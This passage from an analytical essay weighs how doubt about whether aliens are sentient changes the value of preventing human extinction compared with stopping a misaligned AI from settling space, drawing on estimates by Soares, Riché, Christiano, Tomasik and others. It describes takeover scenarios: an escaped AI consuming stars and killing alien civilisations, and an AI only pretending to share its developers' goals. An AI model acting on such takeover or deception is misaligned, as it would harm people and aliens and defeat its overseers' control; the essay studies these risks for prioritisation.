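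In practice, some of the doubt will apply to both Earth's machines and alien ones, and some only to alien ones. Let c be the probability that alien machines in the settled region have experience if machine experience is possible at all. If Earth's machines would certainly have it in that case, expansion is worth d(e − s·c·a). With d = 0.9, as in the survey, and c = 0.3, that is 0.77. The overall probability of alien experience is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Using 0.27 as q and leaving e at 1 would give 0.87, which is too high because it ignores the 10% chance that Earth's machines feel nothing either.

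### Whether civilizations would choose materials that feel

The formula for shared doubt assumes that everyone uses machines whether or not machines can feel, but a civilization that values experience might choose differently. If it learned that silicon can't support experience, it could build with another material, keep biological bodies, or use unfeeling probes to prepare homes for living settlers.

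Suppose there is a 50% chance that silicon supports experience, and that if it doesn't, Earth's settlers will find out and avoid it while aliens use it anyway. Expansion is worth 0.52 if silicon supports experience and 1 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.76, the same as when the doubt is only about aliens. If Earth's settlers have only a 50% chance of avoiding the mistake of using silicon that doesn't support experience, the average is 0.51. If both sides always avoid that mistake, expansion is worth 0.52 either way.

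Whether aliens would be equally careful depends partly on whether their founders could feel. A species that feels has a reason to investigate which materials can support feeling, while one that doesn't feel will probably use whichever materials take the fewest resources.

Even if the settlers cared about experience, they would need a way to detect it. Schneider proposes a test that uses brain implants. If engineers replace a part of the brain involved in consciousness with a silicon chip, and the patient loses some kind of experience, silicon may be unsuitable for supporting consciousness. The engineers could then try other materials until they found one that worked.

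But a patient who reports a loss might have a faulty chip. If the chip worked perfectly, the patient would report that everything was normal, even if something had disappeared, because the chip would send the same signals to the muscles that control speech. Pober and Schwitzgebel likewise think it is reasonable to doubt what people would report in the middle of such a replacement. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that disagreement about whether AI systems are conscious could be deep and hard to resolve. Some people may form emotional bonds with AI and take its consciousness for granted, while others find the idea absurd.

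A careful civilization could delay expansion to do research, since by Ord's estimate a million-year delay would shrink the reachable region by only about one part in 5,000. But everyone capable of launching probes would have to wait too. A group that didn't care about experience, or was already convinced its machines had it, could leave first and take the best galaxies. It therefore seems too optimistic to assume that a civilization will choose the right materials just because most of its members would want to.

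### What q does to the value of preventing extinction

We can combine q with an estimate of how much of the region others would settle, though only as an illustration, because neither number is well established. We use Riché's best guess that others would recover 84% of the resources that Earth's civilization would have used. We also assume that others would create exactly as much value from those resources as humans would if the others are sentient, and none if they aren't.

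If the others are certainly sentient, they replace 84% of what human extinction would lose, so preventing extinction is worth 84% less than if nobody else would come. At q = 0.25, it is worth only 0.84 × 0.25 = 21% less. Preventing extinction therefore keeps 16% of its original value in the first case and 79% in the second, almost five times as much. The expected shares of 30% to 35% that we got from Soares's odds would reduce the value by 25% to 29%.

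Riché's argument for shifting effort toward alignment is strong at q = 1 but loses most of its force at q = 0.25, because most of the galaxies that others took would then contain nobody who could benefit from them.

But this is true only if the doubt is about aliens alone. If q is 0.25 because there is a 25% chance that machines can feel, and machines will run both futures, preventing extinction is worth 0.25 × (1 − 0.84) = 0.04 per unit. Without aliens, it would be worth 0.25, so aliens still reduce its value by 84%.

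## What a misaligned AI from Earth would cost others

An engineered pandemic or a misaligned AI could kill every human, and the two disasters may be equally bad for people on Earth. But the AI could then settle the galaxies that humans would have reached, taking space that the pandemic would have left for aliens.

A unit of resources is worth s·q·a on average after the pandemic and m after the AI takes over, so the AI is the worse disaster whenever m is less than s·q·a. For example, s might still be 0.8 and a 0.6, while the AI's galaxies have a small value, m = 0.05, because some of its programs enjoy their work. The AI is then worse if q exceeds 0.05/0.48, or about 0.10.

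| Value left per unit | q = 1 | q = 0.25 | q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out and others may come | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0 |
| A misaligned AI settles the region | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If aliens feel nothing and have no other value, the AI causes no extra loss, and with these numbers the outcome is slightly better than extinction. Someone who values unfeeling civilizations at n = 0.3 would still prefer extinction at q = 0, because extinction leaves 0.24 per unit, unless they value an unfeeling AI similarly.

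An aligned expansion would be worth 1 per unit. A misaligned AI would reduce that by 0.95, whether or not aliens are sentient. Extinction would reduce it by 0.52 if aliens are certainly sentient, and by 0.88 if the probability that they are sentient, q, is 0.25. Preventing the AI disaster is therefore worth 1.8 times as much as preventing extinction if aliens are certainly sentient, but only 1.08 times as much at q = 0.25.

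An early forum post, *Alien colonization of Earth's impact*, made this argument without numbers. It suggested that a rogue AI would probably keep Earth's surroundings for itself, whereas a biotechnology or nanotechnology disaster would leave them open to aliens, so AI risk deserves more of our effort. A reply to the post used Finnveden's estimates to quantify the difference. If alien settlement is as good as human settlement, and the AI's future is worth no more than empty space, preventing the AI is about three times as good as preventing extinction. If there is only a 25% chance that the aliens are sentient, the ratio falls to about 1.2.

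Another reply pointed out that many AI catastrophes might not involve a single machine that kills everyone and then spreads. If half of takeovers lead to expansion and the rest leave the region open, a takeover leaves an average of 0.265 per unit at q = 1, which is much better than 0.05 but well below the 0.48 that extinction leaves.

### Why a random alien might do better than a rogue AI

Although Soares doubted that most aliens feel, he expected a random alien species to use a galaxy far better than a misaligned AI would. His collaborator Rob Bensinger sorted possible futures into seven classes and asked him for odds in several scenarios. In one of them, humans survive but somehow never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Soares gave evolved aliens a 50% chance of eventually taking over Earth's region, misaligned AI built by aliens 30%, and humans 20%. Converted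 to percentages, his odds for how that future would turn out are:

| Outcome for the region | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least 95% of its potential value | 3% |
| Less, but at least as good as filling it with glorious human civilizations | 15% |
| Less, but at least as good as filling it with fairly happy lives like those of 2022 | 21% |
| Less, but no worse than empty, with a lot of experience | 15% |
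| No worse than empty, with little or no experience | 42% |
| Worse than empty | 3% |
| About as bad as physically possible | under 0.5% |

Soares called such numbers rough, unstable and off the cuff. He was highly confident that a misaligned AI from Earth would lead to a future with little or no experience. If misaligned AIs built by aliens always led to such a future too, they would account for 30 of the 42 points in that row, leaving only 12 for the 70% of cases in which evolved aliens or humans kept control. That seems low for someone who thought most aliens might well be unconscious, unless he counted many unconscious civilizations among the better outcomes.

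He ranked AI lower mainly because of how it acquires its goals. He thought humans came to care about strangers because our ancestors depended on people outside their families, couldn't calculate what each favor would bring them, and changed too quickly for natural selection to reduce their sympathy. Another social species might have gone through something similar. But AI training rewards success at tasks that developers chose, and he saw less reason for that to produce anything we would recognize as worthwhile. He also expected the result to be simpler and more uniform than an alien civilization.

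The other reason was that a misaligned AI would probably not be conscious. Soares was about 90% confident that if you made hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than 1% of them would be conscious. He attributed human consciousness to evolutionary accidents, which he thought were much less likely to recur in a process that selects for intelligence than in one that selects for survival and reproduction.

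He admitted that the argument about goals could also favor the machine. Aliens who share some of our concerns can work against them as well as for them, whereas a machine that cares only about molecular patterns has no interest in cruelty. He still guessed that aliens would be better, because their concerns overlap with ours.

A misaligned AI from Earth might take galaxies from another misaligned AI rather than from the aliens who built it, since Soares guessed that a third of advanced species destroy themselves this way. He had little argument for the figure. He thought some species, such as hive minds, could solve the alignment problem without rushing, and he would have guessed lower than a third if humanity, the only advanced species we can observe, were doing better.

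If rogue machines would have taken a third of the galaxies that others settle, and those machines are also worth 0.05 per unit, extinction leaves at most 0.33 rather than 0.48. This reduces the potential loss by almost a third, but the threshold for q at which the AI becomes worse than extinction rises only from 0.10 to 0.11. Here q counts only aliens who kept control of their machines.

### What would happen to aliens in its path

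Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Chapter 9 ends a story in which this happens, and raises the possibility that the AI will meet aliens hundreds of millions of years later. The online supplement page *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* says the chapter is partly meant to convey the stakes beyond Earth. The page cites Hanson and colleagues for the idea that other civilizations may exist very far away, but doesn't estimate how much those civilizations would lose.

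Another page of the supplement, *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, includes a parable by Soares in which an AI escapes, pulls the hydrogen out of the Sun for fuel and spreads at nearly the speed of light. It tears apart other stars, including some that young alien civilizations orbit, and burns the aliens and their children to death. It then fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that satisfy drives left over from its training, though nobody watches them and the AI never felt anything.

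Soares wrote the parable for people who hope an AI's goals will at least be complex, and its puppet shows are very complex but worthless. But its aliens can suffer, which makes the parable closer to a bad case than a typical one by Soares's own odds. Three years before the book, he thought it more likely that few advanced species are sentient than that many are.

In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also respond to people who would welcome AI as humanity's successor. They say they would love a future full of strange minds, and see this as a reason to keep power away from a mind that would kill its neighbors or prevent new ones from arising. They compare this to the paradox of tolerance, the idea that a tolerant society can't tolerate those who would abolish tolerance.

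Aliens who had already spread to many galaxies would be in much less danger. In 2022, Soares expected a rogue AI to take over space only up to the borders that distant alien superintelligences defend, and he doubted that there is any way to destroy a rival of that size using few resources. Aliens who hadn't yet left their planet would be most at risk of violence.

*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes sending aliens a message. If they prepared for such an AI, it would gain less from taking over Earth and might be slightly less likely to try. The message could also ask them to treat an AI better if it had treated its creators well, which would give the AI a reason to spare us.

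A signal sent on the same day as probes travelling at 90% of light speed would reach a planet 900 million light-years away about 100 million years before the probes, ignoring the expansion of space. But the aliens would need to be listening when it arrived, and then survive long enough to use the extra time. The threat of sending a signal also seems a weak deterrent, because an AI that could reach millions of galaxies could lose many of them and still gain a great deal.

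### Keeping a misaligned AI from settling space

In *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring* (2025), Riché assumed that if humanity's civilization never reached space, others would recover 75% of the value it would have created. This figure combines his estimate that they would take 84% of the resources with a guess that they would use them 90% as well. He also assumed that a misaligned AI would create nothing of value and would have a 50% chance of settling space.

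He then compared the value of work on different goals, adjusting for the difficulty of changing a probability that is already close to 0 or 1. These are his results if humanity has a 50% chance of aligning its AI, with the value of making expansion aligned set at 100%:

| Goal of the work | If others recover nothing | If others recover 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Make expansion from Earth aligned if it happens | 100% | 100% |
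| Make expansion likelier, for example by preventing pandemics | 56% | 14% |
| Keep a misaligned AI from settling space | 0% | 56% |

Keeping a misaligned AI on Earth goes from having no value to having more than half the value of aligning it. Preventing pandemics loses three quarters of its value.

The 75% doesn't include any special doubt about whether aliens are sentient. If we multiply it by q = 0.25, the figure for keeping the AI at home falls from 56% to 14%, and the figure for preventing pandemics rises from 14% to 46%. Doubt about alien sentience largely restores the usual ranking, at least if the same doubt doesn't apply to humanity's descendants.

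In Riché's model, if humanity has a 1% chance of achieving alignment, keeping a misaligned AI at home is worth only 19% as much as alignment work. The value is this low because he assumes that aliens are as bad at alignment as we are, so misaligned AIs would take most of the galaxies we leave open anyway. If only a third of alien civilizations fail, as Soares guessed, and the rest are sentient and do as well as aligned humans, the same method makes keeping the AI at home worth about seven times as much as alignment work. Even with a 25% chance of alignment, it is worth nearly twice as much. So the choice between them depends heavily on whether humanity is unusually bad at alignment, which we can't check without meeting other civilizations.

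Riché also raised the more speculative possibility that some safety work does harm. For example, researchers might stop an early AI that would have killed everyone and then died out, only for a later misaligned AI to take over and spread. Humanity would have survived a little longer, but if aliens would have used the galaxies well, they could lose a great deal. He offered this mainly for debate, and acting on it would require considerable confidence in s, q and a.

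A reader asked Riché whether "alignment" must then mean more than alignment with human values. He answered that he was writing for people who want to be impartial between species. Such a person, if they value some things only because humans value them, should also value some things only because aliens do. Few AI developers have this kind of impartiality in mind when they try to make a model do what its users want.

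#### Whether an aversion to space would last

To keep a misaligned AI from expanding into space, Riché suggests training early systems toward the values we would want them to have if alignment failed. One such value could be a preference against settling space. If alignment succeeded, the AI would accept correction, and its developers could replace this preference with better values.

This safeguard matters only if alignment fails, and the same failure could ruin it. Riché acknowledges that training an AI not to care about survival or long-term influence may not work fully, especially if the AI is only pretending to share its developers' goals. But the safeguard could still work in some cases where alignment fails, because a simple aversion may be easier to teach than everything humans care about.

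An AI's other goals could outweigh even a real aversion to expansion. An AI that dislikes settling galaxies but badly wants paperclips might settle them anyway. It might also send out police probes in self-defence if it feared that rivals would come for the Solar System. Indifference to the distant future could prevent expansion better than an aversion, because an AI that cares only about the next century gains nothing from a galaxy it would reach in a million years.

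The preference for staying home would then have to survive in every successor the AI built, and in every other AI on Earth with access to a launcher. It would also have to last a very long time, because by Ord's figures an AI that stayed home for ten million years and then decided to expand could still reach about 99.8% of the region. Some chance of success may justify trying, but it would be rash to rely on an AI's preferences staying fixed for longer than humans have existed.

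Under Riché's plan, humanity might also lose the galaxies it had hoped to settle if the developers aligned the AI in every other respect but couldn't remove the aversion. The plan relies on the AI accepting correction, so that part of alignment has to work very well.

### Whether the AI's own future could be good

So far we have assumed that m is close to zero, which may be too low. A misaligned AI might feel things, or it might pursue goals that we would come to respect. If so, the galaxies it takes would still have some value.

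In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms might recover 25% of the value lost by failing to align it, and said that more thinking could move that figure down to 0% or above 90%. If we read his guess as m = 0.25, the AI is worse than extinction only if q is above 0.52. If m is above 0.48, the AI is never worse, however likely the aliens are to be sentient, because extinction leaves at most 0.48.

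Christiano thought people reach optimistic answers too easily by comparing AI to children. He wrote that it would be just as accurate to compare it to companies, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximizing some strange descendant of profit. He also distinguished whether an AI matters morally from whether what it wants is good. We might owe kindness to a conscious AI and still have good reason not to give it the universe, just as we can owe kindness to a person we would never elect. He worried that developers would soon be able to build systems that seem lovable regardless of what they are like inside.

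He did think that some unaligned AIs would make such good successors that he would rather hand over control to them than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. His main candidate, which he called implausible, was a civilization that evolved inside a computer simulation and was then given control of the real world. Its history would be roughly the same kind as ours, but the AI that companies are building has a different kind of history. Riché made a related point in reply to a reader, saying that we can treat humanity as one draw from the range of civilizations that evolve, but that a misaligned AI isn't drawn from that range.

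The presence of aliens makes Christiano's test harder to pass because it raises the value of the gamble, which a successor has to beat. The gamble is worth 0.90 per unit if extinction leaves nothing, but about 0.95 if extinction leaves 0.48.

Barnett (2024) went much further than Christiano, arguing in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that on the total view the value of aligning AI is unclear and plausibly close to neutral. The total view doesn't favor human preferences over others, and an AI that wants paperclips may be as pleased to get them as a person is to get a luxury watch. Barnett thought consciousness probably arises in any sufficiently sophisticated mind. Octopuses and humans both seem to have it, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 500 million years ago.

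He also doubted that aligned AI would do much better. Few humans are trying to fill the universe with happy beings. Most want comfort for themselves and their families, many want to leave nature alone, and we breed conscious animals mainly for food. If future people mostly use AI to produce what they want to consume, whether their machines can feel will depend on which designs are cheapest, as it would under an unaligned AI. Developers also train AI largely on human writing, so it may pick up many of our ideas about what matters even if it doesn't share our exact preferences.

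This last point is a serious challenge to Soares's ranking. A misaligned AI from Earth would have learned from human writing, which no alien has read, so in that respect it may have more in common with us than any species that evolved elsewhere. But as Barnett accepts, an AI can understand an idea, such as kindness, without caring about it.

Ryan Greenblatt replied that the value ordinary economic activity happens to produce hardly matters. Someone who deliberately uses computers to create good lives could produce vastly more value per unit of computing than would arise as a by-product of making goods. The value of the future then depends on who would try to do this, and he expected thoughtful humans to converge on it more often than AIs. On this view, even a small minority of altruists could be responsible for most of the value in an aligned future.

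Rohin Shah gave a simple model of why humans might be the safer choice. Suppose a million sets of values are compatible with humanity's moral ideas, and living humans hold a thousand of them, including yours. An aligned AI that weighs those thousand equally gives yours a weight of one in a thousand, compared with an expected weight of one in a million under an unaligned AI whose values are drawn at random from the million.

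Barnett asked whether the same reasoning should make Shah afraid of his own grandchildren, whose values he can't know either. Shah answered that he was somewhat worried about them, but that he shared far more background with future humans than with an AI. Someone who already holds a particular view should probably prefer to keep the people who share it, as the model implies. How strong this preference should be depends on the figure of a million, which Shah chose only for illustration. If AIs trained on human writing end up with values from a much narrower range, the advantage of keeping those people shrinks.

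Barnett's argument about consciousness has a further consequence for aliens. If sophisticated minds almost always feel, that raises m, but it raises q as well. Suppose m is then 0.25 and q is 1. Extinction leaves 0.48, so the AI still costs 0.23 more. If experience is instead rare in machines, suppose m is 0 and q is 0.25 because only some aliens preserve it. The AI then costs 0.12 more. For the AI to be the *better* disaster, it would have to do well in a universe where the aliens mostly don't. That is possible, since only the AI learned from human writing, but evidence that minds in general are conscious doesn't support it. (An AI whose programs mostly suffered would make m negative and the comparison worse for it.)

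### Killing aliens, preventing them and taking their space

The formula gives every displaced unit the same weight, but the AI could displace aliens in different ways. It could kill aliens who already exist. It could use up a planet where intelligent life would have evolved later. Or it could take an empty galaxy that aliens from elsewhere would have reached, without directly harming them.

Suppose the AI takes 1,000 galaxies. One of them contains a young civilization of ten billion individuals on a single planet. Another ten contain planets where a civilization would have evolved. Distant aliens would have settled the other 989. All of these aliens, actual and possible, are sentient and happy.

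On the total view, the killings are a tiny part of the loss, because happiness lost when an alien never exists counts as much as the same amount lost when an alien is killed. Almost all the lost welfare is in the many empty galaxies that could have supported life. A single galaxy with a hundred billion stars, and Bostrom's ten billion people around each, would hold 10²¹ people at a time, a hundred billion times the population of the young civilization.

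Rights-based views focus on the young civilization. The AI kills ten billion individuals who had a right not to be killed, and most people would call that an atrocity even if nothing else were at stake. If a species never evolves, it has no members whose rights the AI could violate. The 989 empty galaxies are harder to judge, because it is unclear whether anyone can have a claim to a place they haven't reached. Perhaps the first to arrive may take what nobody owns, or perhaps they may do so only if they leave a fair share for others.

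Soares suggested that fairness might turn out to be one of humanity's major values, and that it would be good for aliens to get their fair share of the universe. But if humanity could reach three times as much as its neighbors, he thought it probably shouldn't give them a third of its stars to make the shares equal, because humans would usually create more value with those stars.

Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On these views, preventing a species from ever existing wrongs no one. Taking over an empty galaxy also mostly prevents births, though it could harm aliens who already exist if they live long enough to want the space.

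These views differ over the young civilization. The version Barnett discusses counts only people alive now or in the near future. On this version, alignment is clearly valuable because it protects living humans, but the deaths of aliens born 500 million years from now, shortly before the AI arrives, do not count. Another version also counts anyone who will exist whatever we do. It includes those aliens because, if the AI travels nearly as fast as any signal, nothing we do on Earth can affect whether they are born.

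For someone with that second view, a misaligned AI is worse than a pandemic only to the extent that there are living aliens in its path, and there may be none. The difference then depends mainly on how many young civilizations the AI would reach before they could defend themselves, and very little on the estimate of s. Whether those aliens can feel still matters on a person-affecting view that counts only experience, but someone who bases rights on the ability to plan and choose would object to killing them at any value of q.

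The distinction also limits the earlier result that aliens don't affect the comparison between an aligned expansion and a misaligned one. That result assumes that both take the same galaxies and treat any inhabitants the same way. Humans could at least leave inhabited planets alone, and Soares expected our distant descendants not to be cruel to aliens too weak to fight back. Others would lose the empty galaxies either way, but the ten billion would die only under the AI. Anyone who gives killing special weight therefore has a reason to care about alignment for the aliens' sake, and that reason is stronger if there are more young civilizations.

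## When sentient aliens would add suffering

The average value of a galaxy that sentient aliens use, a, can be negative, depending partly on how heavily we weigh suffering. Someone who cares mainly about suffering may therefore think that Earth's settlers would prevent misery by settling galaxies that aliens would otherwise have settled.

Suppose that a galaxy under human values would contain 1.1 units of happiness and 0.1 units of suffering, while one settled by sentient aliens would contain 0.9 units of happiness and 0.3 of suffering. If happiness and suffering count equally, e is 1 and a is 0.6, as in the earlier examples. Now let each unit of suffering count as much as several units of happiness. If others would settle 80% of the region, expansion from Earth adds:

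| Weight of suffering | e | a | q = 1 | q = 0.25 | q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 15 | −0.4 | −3.6 | 2.48 | 0.32 | −0.40 |

At a weight of 3, the aliens' happiness and suffering cancel out, so it doesn't matter whether they are sentient. At 5, a is negative, so the effect of doubt about their sentience reverses, and it is better if they are not sentient.

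At 15, galaxies under human values are bad too, so expansion is worthwhile only as the lesser harm, and only if q is above about 0.14. For someone who counts only suffering, q must be above 0.42. This assumes that the aliens cause three times as much suffering as Earth's settlers. If the aliens and the settlers caused the same amount, expansion from Earth would always increase suffering, because a fifth of the region would otherwise have stayed empty.

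### Tomasik's calculation

Tomasik counts only suffering, and assigns −0.5 to settlement under human values and −1 to settlement by random aliens. With these numbers, expansion from Earth is better if s, the chance that aliens would come later, is above 0.5. The threshold rises to 0.75 if there is an even chance that human values lose control of the expansion.

Human values could stop guiding the expansion if a rogue AI took control, or if competition gradually replaced compassionate settlers with ruthless ones. Tomasik thought a 50% chance of this might be too optimistic, given how often power on Earth has changed hands. He also found it hard to defend a probability above 75% that aliens would come, although he pointed to an argument that the probability is quite high.

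We can extend this calculation by separating out q, the probability that the aliens are sentient. Let −1 be the value of settlement by *sentient* aliens, and suppose that unfeeling ones cause no suffering. Leaving the region open is then worth −s·q, so the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75 apply to s·q instead of s. If s is 0.8, q must be above 0.63 when human values are sure to prevail, and above 0.94 when there is an even chance that they won't. With Riché's estimate of 84% for s, the thresholds for q are 0.60 and 0.89. The 30% to 35% that we got from Soares's odds is below all four thresholds, and would be too low even if aliens were certain to settle everything.

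So doubt about alien sentience weakens the case for expansion here, whereas it strengthened that case when the aliens' lives were good. As before, this holds only if the doubt is specific to aliens. If it extends equally to Earth's settlers, the thresholds apply to s alone.

In Tomasik's second version, aliens are as likely as humans to lose control of their AI. Let H be the value of settlement by a rogue AI, whoever built it. If the chance of losing control is 50%, expansion from Earth is better when s is above (H − 0.5)/(H − 1). This threshold is 0.5 if rogue AIs cause no suffering, 0.75 if H is −1, and 0.875 if H is −3. The threshold rises as H falls because both civilizations run the same risk, so the worse a rogue AI would be, the less it matters that humans are kinder than aliens. If q multiplies all the harm on the alien side, the thresholds again apply to s·q.

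Tomasik mentioned another consideration against expansion, though he thought its effect was probably weak. If aliens reason somewhat as we do, a decision on Earth not to expand makes it slightly more likely that they will decide the same.

### Why expansion might increase suffering

Tomasik was far from sure that human settlement would be kinder than alien settlement. He put the probability that human expansion would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70%. That estimate excludes happiness, which he agreed expansion would plausibly increase, and any deals that suffering reducers might make with people who want to expand.

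One reason is that settlers could use far more energy than a planet's wildlife does. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Settlers who captured all the light of a similar star would therefore cause more suffering than the wild animals on an Earth-like planet, unless they caused at least two billion times less suffering per unit of light. Tomasik expected total suffering to rise even if every reachable planet had suffering wildlife and the settlers were committed to helping it.

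He thought humans were probably more empathetic than the average civilization, perhaps because we care for our young and trade with strangers. But any species that builds spaceships may also have done some caring and trading, and we are bound to approve of the morals we grew up with.

This advantage could disappear if human settlers also ran more minds like ours, because we would recognize more suffering in them. If human values halved the suffering in each sentient mind but twice as many of the minds were sentient, human settlement would cause as much suffering as alien settlement.

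#### Whether a paperclip maximizer would be harmless

Tomasik doubted that an AI whose only goal is making paperclips would be ideal for someone who counts only suffering. The AI itself would feel nothing, and its spread would wipe out wild animals on alien planets and so end their suffering, but the workers and scientists it needed might suffer. An AI without general intelligence might not need them, but he found it hard to see how such an AI could cause human extinction.

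He thought some of these AIs would cause much more suffering than an AI with human values and others would cause less. Those most likely to cause less were AIs with the goal of minimizing something, such as cancer or death. In 2021, DiGiovanni very tentatively suggested that misaligned AIs would cause slightly less suffering than humans.

The Center on Long-Term Risk was more worried. It argued that an AI indifferent to suffering would create suffering minds for even the slightest benefit to its goals, and that one such opportunity would be enough. For example, if this could happen in ten independent ways, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one happening is about 40%. The ways are unlikely to be fully independent, though, since most of them require that machines can suffer. The center also acknowledged that an indifferent AI might create happy minds by accident. That possibility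 is less reassuring to people who give suffering more weight than happiness.

### Whether aliens would be worse

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argued in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that people who are pessimistic about humanity's future should be even more pessimistic about the alternatives. If our descendants are likelier than aliens to share our values, and human settlement would still be bad, then alien settlement would probably be worse. In that case, preventing human extinction does less harm than a pessimist would otherwise think.

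In an example with made-up numbers, a pessimist expects human settlement of space to produce 40 units of happiness and 60 of suffering, for a total of −20. If aliens settled space on the same scale with half the ratio of happiness to suffering, they would produce 25 and 75, for a total of −50. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guessed that there is a 30% chance of someone else settling space if humans die out, which makes extinction worth −15. Preventing extinction is then worth −5, compared with −20 if nobody else would come. An optimist who expects 80 units of happiness and 20 of suffering from humans would lower the value of preventing extinction from 60 to 50, which is proportionally a much smaller change.

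Most of the pessimist's revision disappears if the aliens have only a 25% chance of being sentient. Preventing extinction is then worth about −16. Similarly, Brauner and Grosse-Holz noted that aliens with very strange goals might produce little that we would consider good or bad, which would make their future close to neutral.

DiGiovanni replied with a test for people who expect human settlement to be bad. If the chance that others would settle the region is p, preventing human extinction reduces harm only if their settlement would be more than 1/p times as bad as ours. If p is 30%, it must be more than about 3.3 times as bad, and in the example above it is only 2.5 times as bad. Tomasik's first threshold follows from the same rule, since alien settlement that would be twice as bad as ours must have more than a 50% chance of happening.

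The factor becomes 1/(s·q) when it includes doubt about sentience. Using Riché's 84% for s would lower it to 1.2 if the aliens are certainly sentient (q = 1), but it is 3.4 at q = 0.35 and 4.8 at q = 0.25. DiGiovanni noted that even 1/p is slightly too low, because a later civilization would reach less of the region and so do less harm there.

It is hard to say whether aliens would be several times worse than humans. DiGiovanni thought that if concern for others comes from cooperation and rational reflection, aliens would plausibly have about as much of it as we do. If impartial concern is instead a product of particular cultures on Earth, humans may be unusual in having it. One point against humans is that they seem uniquely prone among primates to planned aggression, as opposed to lashing out when provoked.

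A reader suggested to DiGiovanni that the aliens who settle space may not be typical, because a civilization that wants as much life as possible, whatever its quality, would presumably settle more galaxies than one that considers whether the lives would be good. DiGiovanni found this reasonable, but replied that evolution might not produce creatures with that preference, since humans mostly don't have it. The same selection could also happen on Earth, where the people most eager to leave may be the least worried about suffering. The reader's point is therefore a better argument that a is low than that humans would be much kinder than aliens.

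The same reader pointed out that compassion could make things worse, because a civilization that cares about suffering gives its rivals something to threaten. The Center on Long-Term Risk likewise warned that a ruthless faction might create suffering to extort a compassionate one. Rivals would have no reason to threaten unfeeling machines this way unless those machines valued the welfare of others. If such threats are a large source of future suffering, compassionate settlers from Earth could increase it just by living near aliens.

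As of 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agendas deal with AI systems, not aliens, but one of them, on "safe Pareto improvements", is relevant to such conflicts. These are changes to how parties bargain that leave none of them worse off. For example, a civilization might agree in advance to settle disputes in a way that makes threats less destructive if negotiations fail.

### Cosmic rescue missions

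Settlers from Earth could reduce alien suffering by taking the space where it would have happened, but they might also help aliens who already exist. The philosopher David Pearce uses the phrase "cosmic rescue missions" for sending probes to relieve the suffering of wild creatures on other planets. He argues that even people who care only about suffering shouldn't simply welcome human extinction, because only our descendants, or the superintelligences that succeed them, could carry out such missions.

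Tomasik called this a nice idea but expected expansion to spread more wild suffering than it relieved. Nobody has found any alien creatures to rescue, and most alien life may resemble bacteria or plants. Environmentalists might want to leave alien life alone, and others might not want to pay for a mission unless they could also mine the planet. But we know that animals from Earth can suffer. Many lifeless planets could probably support them, and almost any planet could become a computer that simulates them. Scattering capsules of microbes from which life might evolve is also much easier than sending probes that can manage an ecosystem.

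He did not expect people to spread wildlife very widely. Making a planet habitable would take at least thousands of years, and he thought human-level digital minds would arrive within a few hundred. Such minds don't need habitable planets, so simulations may be the larger risk.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's rough estimate favors rescue. They guessed a 20% chance that the universe is already full of things we would care about on reflection, a category that is broader than wild aliens and might even include fundamental physical processes. If the universe is like this, they assumed, future altruists would spend 25% of their resources on reducing existing harm. They also assumed that future people would spend 40 times as much on helping as on deliberately causing harm.

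Multiplying 20% by 25% gives 5%, so altruists would relieve about 5 units of suffering for every 100 units of resources used to help or harm. The harmful uses would create about 2.5 units. On this estimate, humanity's survival would prevent twice as much suffering as it causes. Brauner and Grosse-Holz called the inputs wild guesses. They called the result an upper bound because altruists might run out of suffering to relieve.

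DiGiovanni accepted every step except the ratio of 40 to 1, and thought 10 to 1 was the most one could justify. At 10 to 1, spending on harm creates 10 units of suffering while altruists relieve 4.5. The two sides break even at 21 to 1. He suspected that many well-meaning settlers would try to help by creating more life, including lives with terrible suffering, and that evolution and culture both favor people who want life to spread.

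The estimate also leaves out suffering that nobody intends. In Tomasik's scenarios, most harm comes from settlers who create suffering minds because it is useful, or who don't think about them. If unintended suffering were as common as intended suffering, the gain from rescue would disappear even at 40 to 1. It could easily be at least that common, since almost none of the suffering on factory farms, for example, happens because anyone wants animals to suffer.

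The case for rescue depends on whether wild creatures are sentient, not on whether the aliens who might settle space are. If the universe contained many suffering animals but no spacefaring aliens, suffering reducers could rescue animals without displacing anyone.

### How much more suffering must weigh

Giving suffering very slightly more weight than happiness may not be enough to make the average value of a future controlled by evolved aliens negative. We can use Soares's odds for such a future to estimate how much weight is needed. Suppose each outcome he classed as "pretty good" or better scores +1, each dystopia scores −1, and everything else scores 0. The good outcomes are about 8.4 times as likely as the dystopias, so the average is negative only if suffering counts more than about 8.4 times as much as happiness.

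This threshold depends heavily on the scores. If the average dystopia is ten times as bad as the average good outcome is good, the threshold falls to 0.84, and a is negative even without extra weight on suffering. If the average good outcome is ten times as good as the average dystopia is bad, the threshold rises to 84. The probability of a dystopia also matters, and it is small enough that raising it by a few percentage points could halve the threshold.

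The scores also treat good futures as containing no suffering. Suppose each contains 1.1 units of happiness and 0.1 of suffering. Each still scores +1 when happiness and suffering count equally, but the weight on suffering needed to reverse the sign falls from 8.4 to about 5. With 1.25 units of happiness and 0.25 of suffering, it falls to 3.4.

Some outcomes that score 0 should also count against the aliens. If a future with a lot of experience is worth little because happiness and suffering roughly cancel out, it becomes very bad once suffering counts eight times as much. On the other hand, some good outcomes may be civilizations that feel nothing but have worthwhile goals, and anyone who values only experience would not count those as good.

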